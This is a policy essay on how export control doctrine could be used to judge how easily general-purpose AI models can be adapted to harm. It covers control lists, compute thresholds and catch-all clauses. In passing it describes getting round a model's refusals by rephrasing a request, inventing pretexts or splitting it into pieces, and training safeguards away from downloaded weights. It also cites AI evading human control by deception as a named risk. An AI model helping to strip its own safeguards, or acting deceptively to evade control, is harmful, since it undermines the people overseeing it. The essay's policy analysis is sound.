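# Judging how easily general-purpose AI models can be turned to harm: what export control doctrine offers

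## What does it mean to judge an AI model by export control doctrine?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can go to another country. Many of these items have civilian uses, so officials have long had to judge how easily a peaceful item could serve a weapons programme. For example, a computer-controlled machine tool can cut parts for cars or for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. AI models pose a similar problem. A large language model, which writes text and computer code in answer to requests, can find a software flaw for the people who will repair it or for someone who wants to use it to break in.

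The machine tools example comes from a real case. In 2002 and 2003 a small engineering firm in Shah Alam, Malaysia, which also made vehicle parts, cut 14 types of component for a buyer in Dubai. In October 2003 the authorities searched a ship at the Italian port of Taranto and found some of those components, in boxes with the firm's logo, on their way to Libya's uranium enrichment programme. The firm's managers had believed the order was for legitimate oil and gas work, according to the Malaysian police report in Iran Watch's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Taipei Times (2004) reports that when journalists visited the following February, technicians were cutting car parts. A spokeswoman told them that "milling and cutting is the same today as it was before" and that the firm would have no reason to turn down a similar order.

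The language model case is newer. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the AI company Anthropic describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview and shipped 271 additional fixes in its April 2026 release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Anthropic also says its Mythos models are much better at "exploit reasoning", the skill of turning a flaw into a working attack. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security technologist Schneier observes that OpenAI's models and open-source ones are also getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and he expects this to affect both attack and defence.

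An AI model is harder to judge than physical goods in one respect. An expert with the full set of drawings can tell a car part from a centrifuge part, but a model's description of a software flaw is the same text whether a maintainer or an intruder receives it.

### Models and the ways to adapt them

An export lawyer would class both the machine tool and the model as dual-use items, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Official definitions differ slightly. The European Union's, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, refers to civil and military purposes and explicitly includes software and technology. The American one, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that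 administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use exports.

The label "dual-use" is not very informative by itself, since a pickup truck would qualify and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover purely civilian items. For a model, it is more useful to know its adaptability to harm, meaning how readily a person can get it to perform a given harmful task. There are three ways to get a model to do so.

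Prompting changes only the text the user gives the model. If the model refuses a request, the user may rephrase it, invent an innocent reason for it, or split it into pieces that look harmless one by one. Adding tools means connecting the model to other software, such as a program that runs the code it writes or scans a network, so that its answers turn into actions. Further training changes the model itself. The user supplies new examples, and training on them adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

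Which of these routes a person can take depends on how the developer has released the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads it can take all three routes on their own computers, with nobody watching. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API (a programming interface), so they never hold its weights. They can still prompt it, and through an API they can also build tools around it, but every request still passes through the provider's servers. They can train it further only if the provider sells that as a service, and then the provider can inspect the training examples, test the result and shut it off.

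How a model is released also determines what happens to its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. A hosted model can have all of them. The filters and monitoring are mostly separate programs that run alongside the model on the provider's servers, so a person who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. The model's trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but further training can target that too.

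### Three questions about an export

Faced with an application, an export official asks what the item can do, what it will be used for, and who will have it.

Officials answer the first question largely with a control list, a published list of items that need an export licence because of what they can do. For example, under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a milling machine is generally listed if its positioning error along any straight axis is smaller than 6 micrometres, or if it can coordinate five or more axes at once. The buyer's plans don't affect whether a machine is listed, so a workshop that wants one to make engine parts is still buying a listed item. A special-purpose machine that can make only crankshafts or gears is exempt, however precise it is.

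Part of that entry comes close to the idea of adaptability. It covers machine tools that, according to the manufacturer's specifications, "can be equipped" with electronic devices for coordinated cutting in two or more axes. A machine shipped without its controller can therefore still be on the list, because the entry also covers what the machine could do once a buyer made a foreseeable addition.

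The second question is what an exported item will be used for, known as its end use. This question matters most for items that are not on a control list. The Malaysian factory bought about 300 tonnes of aluminium in common industrial grades for the Libyan order. Those grades were not controlled, according to the police report in Iran Watch, so only a rule about the metal's purpose could have stopped the sale. Export law has such rules, called catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its expected end use or end user.

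The third question is about the end user, the person or organisation that will use the item. In an example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the buyer's identity mattered more than the items it wanted. BIS alleged that the Chinese chip company Cambricon had tried to acquire US items in support of China's military modernisation, and added the company to its Entity List, which restricts shipments to the organisations named there.

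In practice, governments check the answers to the three questions against one another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tells them to consider whether the item is appropriate for the stated end use, and whether that end use is appropriate for the end user. Suppose a fruit importer applies for a five-axis milling machine to make turbine blades. The machine suits that use and the importer is reputable, but the application fails because the use doesn't fit the importer's business.

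Export control doctrine rests on a distinction between an item's capability and a person's intent, which matters a good deal for AI. An engineer can measure a machine's accuracy, and the nuclear guidelines specify a method, which is to measure each axis on five machines of the same model and average the results. But measuring the machine cannot reveal what its owner intends to do with it.

In the Malaysian case, the country's nuclear licensing experts studied photographs of the seized components and could not say with confidence that they belonged to a centrifuge. They said that the parts could fit many industrial or even household devices, and that nobody could assign them a definite use without seeing much more of the assembly. According to the police, only the middleman who had placed the order and a consultant he had installed at the factory knew of any arrangement with Libya. US and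 European officials disagreed with the licensing experts, telling reporters that the components were highly sophisticated and had few uses apart from enrichment, according to the Taipei Times.

If those officials were right, the parts themselves were evidence of what the buyer wanted. The fewer peaceful uses an item has, the more one can infer about the buyer's intentions from its design. The machines that cut the parts were no evidence of anyone's intentions, because they could cut almost anything. A general-purpose language model is much more like the machines than the parts, so a customer's access to a model that can find software flaws is almost no evidence of what the customer means to do with those flaws.

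A rating of a model can therefore describe what the model does and how much work it takes to make it do something worse, but not what its users intend. Adaptability is mainly a property of the model, but it also depends partly on the user's resources, since a team with money and trained engineers can adapt the same model more easily than a beginner with a laptop. A rating therefore has to specify what resources it assumes the user has.

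### Where the rules come from

Governments agree on the lists in four multilateral regimes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* sets out:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies, and aims to prevent destabilising accumulations of them.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987 and now with 35 members, tries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.
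- The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, coordinates its 42 members' controls on materials, equipment and technology for chemical and biological weapons.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 members, does the corresponding work for nuclear weapons.

None of this has legal force until a country writes it into its own law. According to its website, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is not a treaty, imposes no binding obligations and has no system for verifying compliance. Each member applies the common guidelines at its own discretion.

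The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) give export controls legal force in the United States, and Regulation 2021/821 does so in the EU. Annex I of the EU regulation lists the items that need authorisation and draws on internationally agreed controls. According to EUR-Lex, unlisted items also need authorisation if they are intended for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. National authorities issue the licences and must ask the exporter about the end user, the destination country and the end use.

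### Why borrow from export control, and why be careful

The comparison appeals mostly because export officials have decades of experience with items that are harmless in most hands and dangerous in a few, and have worked out procedures for telling the cases apart without banning the item. Much of this already applies to AI. CSET, writing during the Biden administration, noted that for more than 30 years US rules have barred unlicensed exports of any US-origin item when the exporter knows that it will support work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This rule also covers language models. CSET concluded that existing catch-all rules could address some of the threats people feared from AI, and saw a risk of overreach in writing new law before checking existing law. The US government has since applied export law directly to AI models, with a licence order on two Anthropic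 models in June 2026.

The case for caution starts with the fact that export control rules developed around transfers between known parties and assume that the recipient can be named. Before a government approves the export of a listed nuclear-related item, the Nuclear Suppliers Group expects it to obtain a statement from the end user saying how and where the item will be used, and an assurance that it will not go into a nuclear explosive. An individual EU licence covers one exporter and one end user for up to two years, and exporters must keep records of the consignee's name and address.

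When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them makes no statement of use and gives no assurance. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once the weights are published, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Export control law also mostly does not cover this case, since software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

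A hosted model fits the pattern badly for a different reason. There is a customer, often with an account and a payment card, but the weights stay with the provider and no item obviously changes hands. However, the provider receives every request its customers make for as long as they remain customers, whereas the Malaysian factory shipped its parts and, according to its spokeswoman, had never asked what they were for.

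General-purpose models are hard to control under either form of release. SIPRI warns that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade, and that many governments have not settled how existing rules apply to models. US export controls also do not reach activity that takes place wholly inside the United States and involves no foreign persons, as CSET acknowledges. Someone in Ohio who uses an American model to attack an American hospital has exported nothing, though the model is as easy to turn to harm there as it would be abroad.

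This last point suggests separating the law's reach from its methods. Lawyers have to decide whether a given release counts as an export, and their answer may depend on the server's location or the user's nationality. They don't have to settle that before anyone can judge whether the official's three questions are good ones to ask about a model, and a test could be useful for rating a model that no export rule covers.

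So the question is which export control tests help in rating how easily a model can be adapted to harm, and for which kind of release. There is some reason to expect different answers for open-weight and hosted models. An evaluator needs only the model to learn what it can do, but someone has to be able to ask users who they are and what they will use it for. A developer who has put the weights on a public website can no longer do that.

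## How do control lists judge what an item can do, and does a general-purpose model fit?

A control list has to describe dangerous items precisely enough that an exporter can check a product against the text without knowing the buyer. Officials write these descriptions in three main ways. They can set a threshold for a property that engineers can measure, such as a milling machine's positioning error. They can limit an entry to items "specially designed" for a listed purpose. For knowledge, they can control only the part "required" to reach a listed level of performance. None of these methods covers a general-purpose language model, and the reason differs for each.

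### Measuring what a rocket could do

The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. The usual explanation is that a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and that a 300 km range is enough to matter strategically in a small region. The category includes space launchers and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere, so a peaceful purpose does not exempt a rocket. Members have also agreed on a strong presumption against approving these exports, whatever their purpose.

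A manufacturer might try to stay under the threshold by advertising a heavier payload and a shorter range. The regime's members therefore agreed to account for an operator's ability to trade payload for range. For example, an invented single-stage rocket has 1,800 kg of propellant, 700 kg of structure and engine, and exhaust that leaves at 2 km per second. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn, its final speed is the exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its mass once the propellant is gone. Its greatest range over flat ground is that speed squared, divided by the acceleration of gravity.

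- With an 800 kg payload, the speed is 2 × ln(3,300 / 1,500), or about 1.58 km per second, and the range is about 250 km.
- With a 500 kg payload, the speed is 2 × ln(3,000 / 1,200), or about 1.83 km per second, and the range is about 340 km.

The manufacturer could truthfully sell this as a 250 km rocket, but it would still be on the list because the buyer could extend its range by loading less, without modifying the rocket.

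Two other features of the missile rules matter for AI. First, officials calculate range from the design, assuming full tanks and the best trajectory, and disregard outside limits such as operating restrictions or the reach of a data link. An operator's promise to keep a drone within 100 km of base therefore has no effect on the range officials assign it. Second, the rules define "capable of" broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of the EAR, treats the phrase in the missile context as equivalent to "usable in". Under the regime's definition of "usable in", an item only has to be suitable for the purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified it for that purpose.

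Most of this would carry over well to AI models. An evaluator could ignore the developer's stated purpose, set aside restrictions that a user can remove, and judge the model in its most harmful configuration. The numerical threshold is harder to carry over. Evaluators can score a model on a harmful task, for example by counting the known software flaws it turns into working attacks, but no control regime has agreed on such a score as a threshold for listing.

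The payload rule works because engineers can calculate a rocket's range with a payload that nobody has flown. Even with an agreed score for models, there is no comparable formula for how good a model will be at a harmful task once someone has added tools or trained it further. An evaluator has to make the adaptation and test the model. A failed attempt may show only that the evaluator lacked skill or gave up too early, so the result is a lower bound on what the model could do.

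### "Specially designed"

Officials tend to use the phrase "specially designed" where they have no convenient numerical threshold. American delegates to COCOM, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, admitted in 1975 that members had resorted to the term when they found it hard to define exactly what equipment they wanted to embargo. The delegates said it meant equipment used solely for a particular purpose. A US appeals court rejected that narrow reading in *United States v. Lachman* (2004), a case about equipment shipped to India. Under the missile regime, equipment still counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has no other use.

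The current American definition of "specially designed" took effect in October 2013 and applies only to list entries that use the term. It works by "catch and release", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain.

The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in the entry. FindLaw's version of the legal text gives the example of a vehicle for carrying swimmers underwater that is designed to dock with a submarine. A second, wider test catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software made for use in or with a listed item.

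The second step exempts some of the items that meet the first. It applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, so a complete machine that meets the first step stays controlled. Screws and other fasteners are exempt whatever their makers intended them for. So is a part with the same function and performance as one in an uncontrolled product already in production, such as a pickup truck, even if the part was first developed for a weapon. An exporter can also ask for a ruling, and the item is exempt if the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree that it doesn't warrant control.

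For AI, the important release is the one for general-purpose items. The State Department's rules, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), apply it to software developed with "no knowledge for use in or with a particular commodity" or type of commodity. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the Commerce Department's parallel definition essentially the same. Under the State Department's version, an exporter needs documents from the time of development to establish that the software was general-purpose.

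The existing list entry closest to a model that is good at hacking is probably the one for software "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, meaning programs that defeat a device's protections to take data or run outside instructions. An official checking a general-purpose model that can write working attacks would first have to decide whether the model's development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for that function. This is doubtful, because the ability to reason about code also serves people who repair it. Even if it did, the general-purpose release would probably apply, because a developer that set out to build an assistant for tasks from tax questions to debugging should have plenty of documents showing that intent.

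This makes "specially designed" close to the opposite of a test for adaptability. It depends on how an item was developed rather than on what others could later do with it. The wider the developer's aims, the stronger the case for releasing a model from the definition, but wide competence also lets users turn the model to purposes the developer never considered.

The word "modified" partly makes up for this. If someone trains a general-purpose model on attack code to break into networks, the modified copy has a known particular purpose, which its maker's records would show. An export official could then treat the copy as a listed item. But this is of limited use for rating the original model, since the entry applies only after the model has been adapted.

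There is also some doubt about which changes would count. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the production release with a fuel pump from an uncontrolled aircraft. The rule treats the pump as equivalent to the original if an engineer reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if the engineer also changes the fuel flow. Training away a model's refusals is hard to classify this way. It adds little or no knowledge, so it resembles reshaping the pump, but it also lets users get answers they couldn't get before, which looks like a change of function.

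### "Required" technology, from algorithm to trained model

Most of what an engineer knows is harmless. Building a missile guidance computer takes arithmetic, for example, but no government wants to require export licenses for arithmetic. Control lists therefore cover only "required" technology, the portion of knowledge that is peculiarly responsible for reaching or exceeding the controlled level of performance.

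The US Export Administration Regulations illustrate the term "required" with an invented product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C together let a manufacturer reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 or more. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer couldn't build the product without the other three. The test is therefore whether a technique brings the product up to the threshold, not whether it is useful.

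Whether AI can count as technology at all depends on definitions. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, technology is specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and it can take the form of plans, models or formulae. SIPRI reads this as wide enough that it could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models, and goes through them one at a time:

- **Algorithms.** Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not be "required", even if the finished model were a controlled item.
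- **Training data.** Raw data enables nothing in particular. But people select it, label it and augment it, and each step makes the data set reflect more of what they want the model to do.
- **Trained models.** Training fixes those choices in the weights, so an official can ask how far the model enables a specific controlled function.

On this account, intention builds up during development, and someone classifying the model can look for signs of it in the model and its data. SIPRI notes that arms manufacturers often collect and label their own training data, or commission someone to do it, which makes classification easier. For example, a model that a missile company has trained on its own radar recordings to recognise warships is a reasonable candidate for control.

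The approach works much less well for a general-purpose language model. Its developer collected text on nearly everything, so the choice of data does not indicate a particular function. SIPRI accepts this limit and says that models designed for a wide variety of applications may still end up in sensitive military systems. The model also has no equivalent of techniques D and E. The same weights produce cooking advice and answers about chemistry, so an exporter cannot separate the dangerous part and apply for a licence for it alone.

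The idea behind the "required" test is still useful if evaluators apply it to a person's performance instead of the model's contents. They can give people a task with and without the model and see whether its help raises their performance past a set level. This resembles the "required" test because it doesn't count what the participants could already do. But it needs a specific task and a threshold, and the control lists supply neither for a general-purpose model.

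### A narrow control that did fit

In January 2020 BIS showed that a list entry can work for AI software when the software has one job. The entry covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model for recognising images, to analyse satellite and aerial pictures automatically. To be on the list, a program had to do four things:

- let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, on screen;
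- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of those examples;
- train the network on them;
- find the same kind of object in new pictures.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

An engineer could check a product against this description in an afternoon. Most image software would fail at least one condition, so the burden on trade was small. But the detail also meant that newer technology could easily fall outside the entry. The entry would not cover a program built on another type of network, or a general-purpose model that can find trucks in a satellite photograph because it learned to interpret pictures of all kinds.

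BIS placed the control in a temporary class for items it wants to restrict before other governments agree to do the same. Controls in this class lapse after a year unless renewed, and BIS renewed this one in 2021. It did not lead to a wider system. In the law review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) describes existing US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed exclusively at niche AI with closed weights, and argues that agencies have declined to impose substantial controls because many would be ineffective. SIPRI is more hopeful about narrow entries and suggests adding them for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters to simplify classification.

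### Entry 4E091, a threshold for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once wrote a control list entry for general-purpose models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, created entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry required a licence to send any country the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers had not published the weights.

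BIS said it chose to control a model's weights rather than its design or code because a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. Producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips over several months or more. BIS also said that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards against helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. It was therefore concerned about adaptation, but did not include it in the technical test.

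That test was the amount of computation used in training, and the entry applied at 10^26 mathematical operations or more. Under the counting method in its notes, a simple network with N weights takes about 2N operations to pass each piece of training data forward through the network and another 4N to work out how the weights should change. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

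The count included all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing data. BIS also tried to close a loophole that would let a developer train a very large model, use it to generate training data, and then train a smaller model on that data with far fewer operations. If more than a tenth of the smaller model's training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

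BIS excluded open-weight models, in line with the general rule that export law mostly doesn't cover published information. It also excluded them because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks for now. As examples of those benefits, it mentioned small research groups that study safety and small firms that build translation software on open models.

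Someone who trained an open-weight model further could also stay outside the entry if the added training stayed within a limit, which the legal text set at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The explanatory text has 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.) BIS wanted to protect people who fine-tune open models for good purposes. But the limit was at least a quarter of the threshold for the most advanced models. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so nearly any harmful adaptation of an open-weight model would have been exempt.

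The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert such a model when a better one was free to download. The legal text turned this comparison of capability back into a measure of computation. An exporter had to work out how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on an aggregate of common benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt, so each time a stronger open-weight model came out, more closed models could have become exempt.

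For models that remained on the list, whether BIS would grant a licence depended mainly on the recipient's country. BIS intended to refuse most applications but created an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, if they met security conditions. The entry also applied to weights that foreign developers had produced on chips made with American technology. BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or APIs, so a customer abroad could still use a model whose weights needed a licence.

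None of this was tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirms that the government never enforced it.

### Is training compute a good stand-in for capability?

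Training compute has practical advantages as a measure. Developers set a compute budget before training, so they know early whether a model will exceed the threshold. Compute is also a single number that can be calculated without agreeing on which harmful tasks to test or running dangerous experiments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It cited research showing that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". But developers keep changing their architectures and training methods, and a better method can achieve the same performance with less compute. A model that would once have been above the threshold can then fall below it. Regulators had the same trouble with computer speed limits in the 1990s.

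There is now good evidence that this has happened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial text-prediction stage. That makes it broadly comparable with the count in entry 4E091. If the entry had stayed in force, the weights of most of these models would probably have needed no licence under it, unless the rule on machine-generated data had put some of them over the threshold.

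The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN's post, forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, a compute threshold might still identify a developer's largest models, including Mythos, the one Anthropic itself singles out for its skill at writing attacks. But this is a guess about undisclosed figures, and the threshold would miss the frontier models below it.

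Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a limit of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities as well as its training compute. A lower threshold would cover the missed models for now, but it would also cover more models that pose little risk, and it would presumably go out of date in the same way.

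Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. He considers it as a way to pace AI development, not to license exports. As a measure of potential harm, it leaves out what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve scientific problems.

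Neither measure tracks harm as directly as the missile regime's payload and range thresholds do. A rocket that can carry 500 kg over 300 km can deliver a warhead, so the threshold describes the harmful act itself. An official can't tell from training compute alone whether a model is better at virology or at chess. BIS chose 10^26 because models below that line were already available from foreign sources, which would make controls on them ineffective, not because models become dangerous there. It wrote that models below the line had already shown "concerning capabilities", though it expected the next generation, above the line, to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly.

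### "Could be easily modified"

The legal text that comes closest to describing adaptability is President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023, which was not an export rule. It defined a "dual-use foundation model", mainly so that the government could require developers to report on their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

To meet the order's definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading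 human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against these uses.

The order's definition is very similar to how officials judge a rocket. They count the range a rocket could reach with a lighter payload, just as the order counted the performance a model could reach after modification. They also disregard operating restrictions, as the order disregarded safeguards. The order's examples named the harmful acts directly, as the missile threshold does and a compute threshold cannot. Unlike the "specially designed" test, the definition did not count a developer's good intentions in the developer's favor.

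But the order never defined "easily". A user might get a model to help with an attack by spending an afternoon rewording a request. A specialist team might get the same result after months of training on data that few people can obtain. One reader could call only the first of these easy, while another could include both because a government could do either. Almost every large model might meet the definition on the second reading, and far fewer on the first. To settle this, the drafters would have had to state who modifies the model, with what money, data, skills and time, and how well it must then perform.

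The order's drafters also fell back on compute when they needed a rule that companies could apply at once. Until the Commerce Department wrote better technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold, unlike the higher one, reflected the idea that some kinds of data bring a model closer to a particular harm. Entry 4E091 later kept the higher threshold and dropped the lower one.

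The order's definition ignored safeguards whether a model was hosted or downloadable. That makes sense for weights that anyone can download, but much less for a model whose provider keeps the safeguards in place. Under the definition, a model behind a well-guarded API would have counted as just as easy to modify as a downloadable copy of the same model.

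## How do catch-all clauses bring in end use and intent?

Catch-all clauses apply to ordinary goods, such as pumps, pipes and furnaces, that no control list can cover. They take effect when the exporter knows, or the government has told the exporter, that an item is destined for a particular harmful use or user. A general-purpose model fits no list entry well, so these clauses seem more promising for AI than control lists.

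### Iraq and the origin of the clauses

In 1989 Consarc, a furnace manufacturer in New Jersey, told the Commerce Department that it planned to sell Iraq a high-performance furnace that could aid a nuclear programme. The department answered, apparently by mistake, that Consarc needed no licence. Iraq said it would make artificial limbs for war victims. But it had ordered four furnaces, two of them from Consarc's British subsidiary, and together they could do far more than that work required. They could melt titanium for missile parts and perhaps uranium or plutonium for bomb cores, according to Milhollin (1990), in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony to Congress by the director of a research group on nuclear arms control.

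Customs officers put a hold on Consarc's shipment of furnaces in June 1990. On 1 July the United States and its allies dropped this type of furnace from their control lists, which removed the simplest ground for stopping the shipment. The furnaces were already in crates when the Commerce Department sent Consarc a letter requiring a licence anyway, under a clause covering items that an exporter knows will help to make nuclear weapons.

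That clause existed because the United States had introduced catch-all controls for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. *"Catch All" Controls*, by the Commerce Department analyst Nilsson (2000), recounts that the country had no equivalent for missiles or for chemical and biological weapons, and that Iraq had been using low-level dual-use goods to make all three. In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the licence requirement to exports that might be related to those weapons. It also put 50 chemicals under worldwide control and created penalties for Americans who knowingly took part in missile or chemical weapons projects.

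The same announcement approved exports of powerful computers to Brazil, India and China, with safeguards meant to keep them in civilian use. Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* calls this unfortunate because such computers are excellent tools for designing missiles and nuclear weapons. So from the start, officials relied on end use to approve exports of capable items as well as to block exports of simple ones.

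Catch-all clauses also made it easier to shorten the control lists after the Cold War. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, by Nilsson's figures, and more than 95 percent of American exports were not on the list. Milhollin thought it was a mistake to rely on catch-all clauses in place of list entries. Listing an item lets the government learn about sales that nobody has yet found suspicious, which a catch-all clause does not do. The government had heard about Iraq's furnace order only because Consarc came forward, and if Iraq had ordered the next furnace from a company that suspected nothing, that company would not have applied for a licence.

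### The American clauses

Most of the US clauses name a harmful use and the countries concerned. An exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to those countries if the exporter knows the item is for that use.

The nuclear clause, in eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, applies if the item will contribute "directly or indirectly" to nuclear explosives or to nuclear facilities without international safeguards. It also covers certain sensitive facilities, such as enrichment plants, even if they have safeguards. A group of trusted countries is exempt. The chemical and biological clause, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, applies to exports to every country, and officials must refuse a licence if they judge that the export would contribute materially to such weapons.

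The missile clause, in eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, covers work on rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km in certain countries, and on those of any range that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that a part will go into a rocket in one of those countries but can't find out the rocket's range. A similar rule for AI would treat gaps in a model's testing as a reason to withhold the model from a suspect user.

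Two further clauses concern armed forces, and their reach depends heavily on the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers every item subject to the EAR that is sent to the Russian or Belarusian military. For China and four other countries, it covers only items listed in a separate supplement, so it would not stop a company from selling office chairs to the Chinese army. The definition of a military end user is broad and includes national police forces. The clause on military intelligence, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, is stricter. It requires a licence to send any item to bodies such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.

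Both military clauses apply when someone intends the item "entirely or in part" for the listed use. The words "in part" would matter a lot for a general-purpose model, because hardly any organisation uses one for a single task. An intelligence bureau that wanted a model mainly for payroll would still meet the condition if it also planned to use the model to maintain its weapons.

### Controls on people instead of items

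Unlike the clauses described so far, section 744.6 can apply without an item subject to the EAR. It bars a "U.S. person" from supporting nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, or certain foreign military intelligence bodies, without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised in the United States, and anyone physically there. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* defines support to include moving foreign goods between two foreign countries and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the forbidden work.

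Suppose an American chemist helps a team abroad train a downloaded open-weight model to plan the production of nerve agents. The weights may be uncontrolled, but the chemist is performing a service and needs a licence for it, which officials would refuse if the help made a material contribution. CSET stresses that the control applies even when the underlying software is foreign or open source, because it restricts the activity rather than the software. For the same reason, CSET thinks it raises no prior-restraint problem under the First Amendment.

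This is the American clause that best fits open-weight models, though it binds only US persons. *Bureau of Industry and Security's End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls (2024)*, a proposed rule, would extend it beyond military intelligence to ordinary military users and other intelligence services. As of August 2026, the text of section 744.6 did not include this extension.

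### What counts as knowing

These clauses depend almost entirely on what the exporter knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them, so an exporter can "know" about a weapons use that nobody has mentioned.

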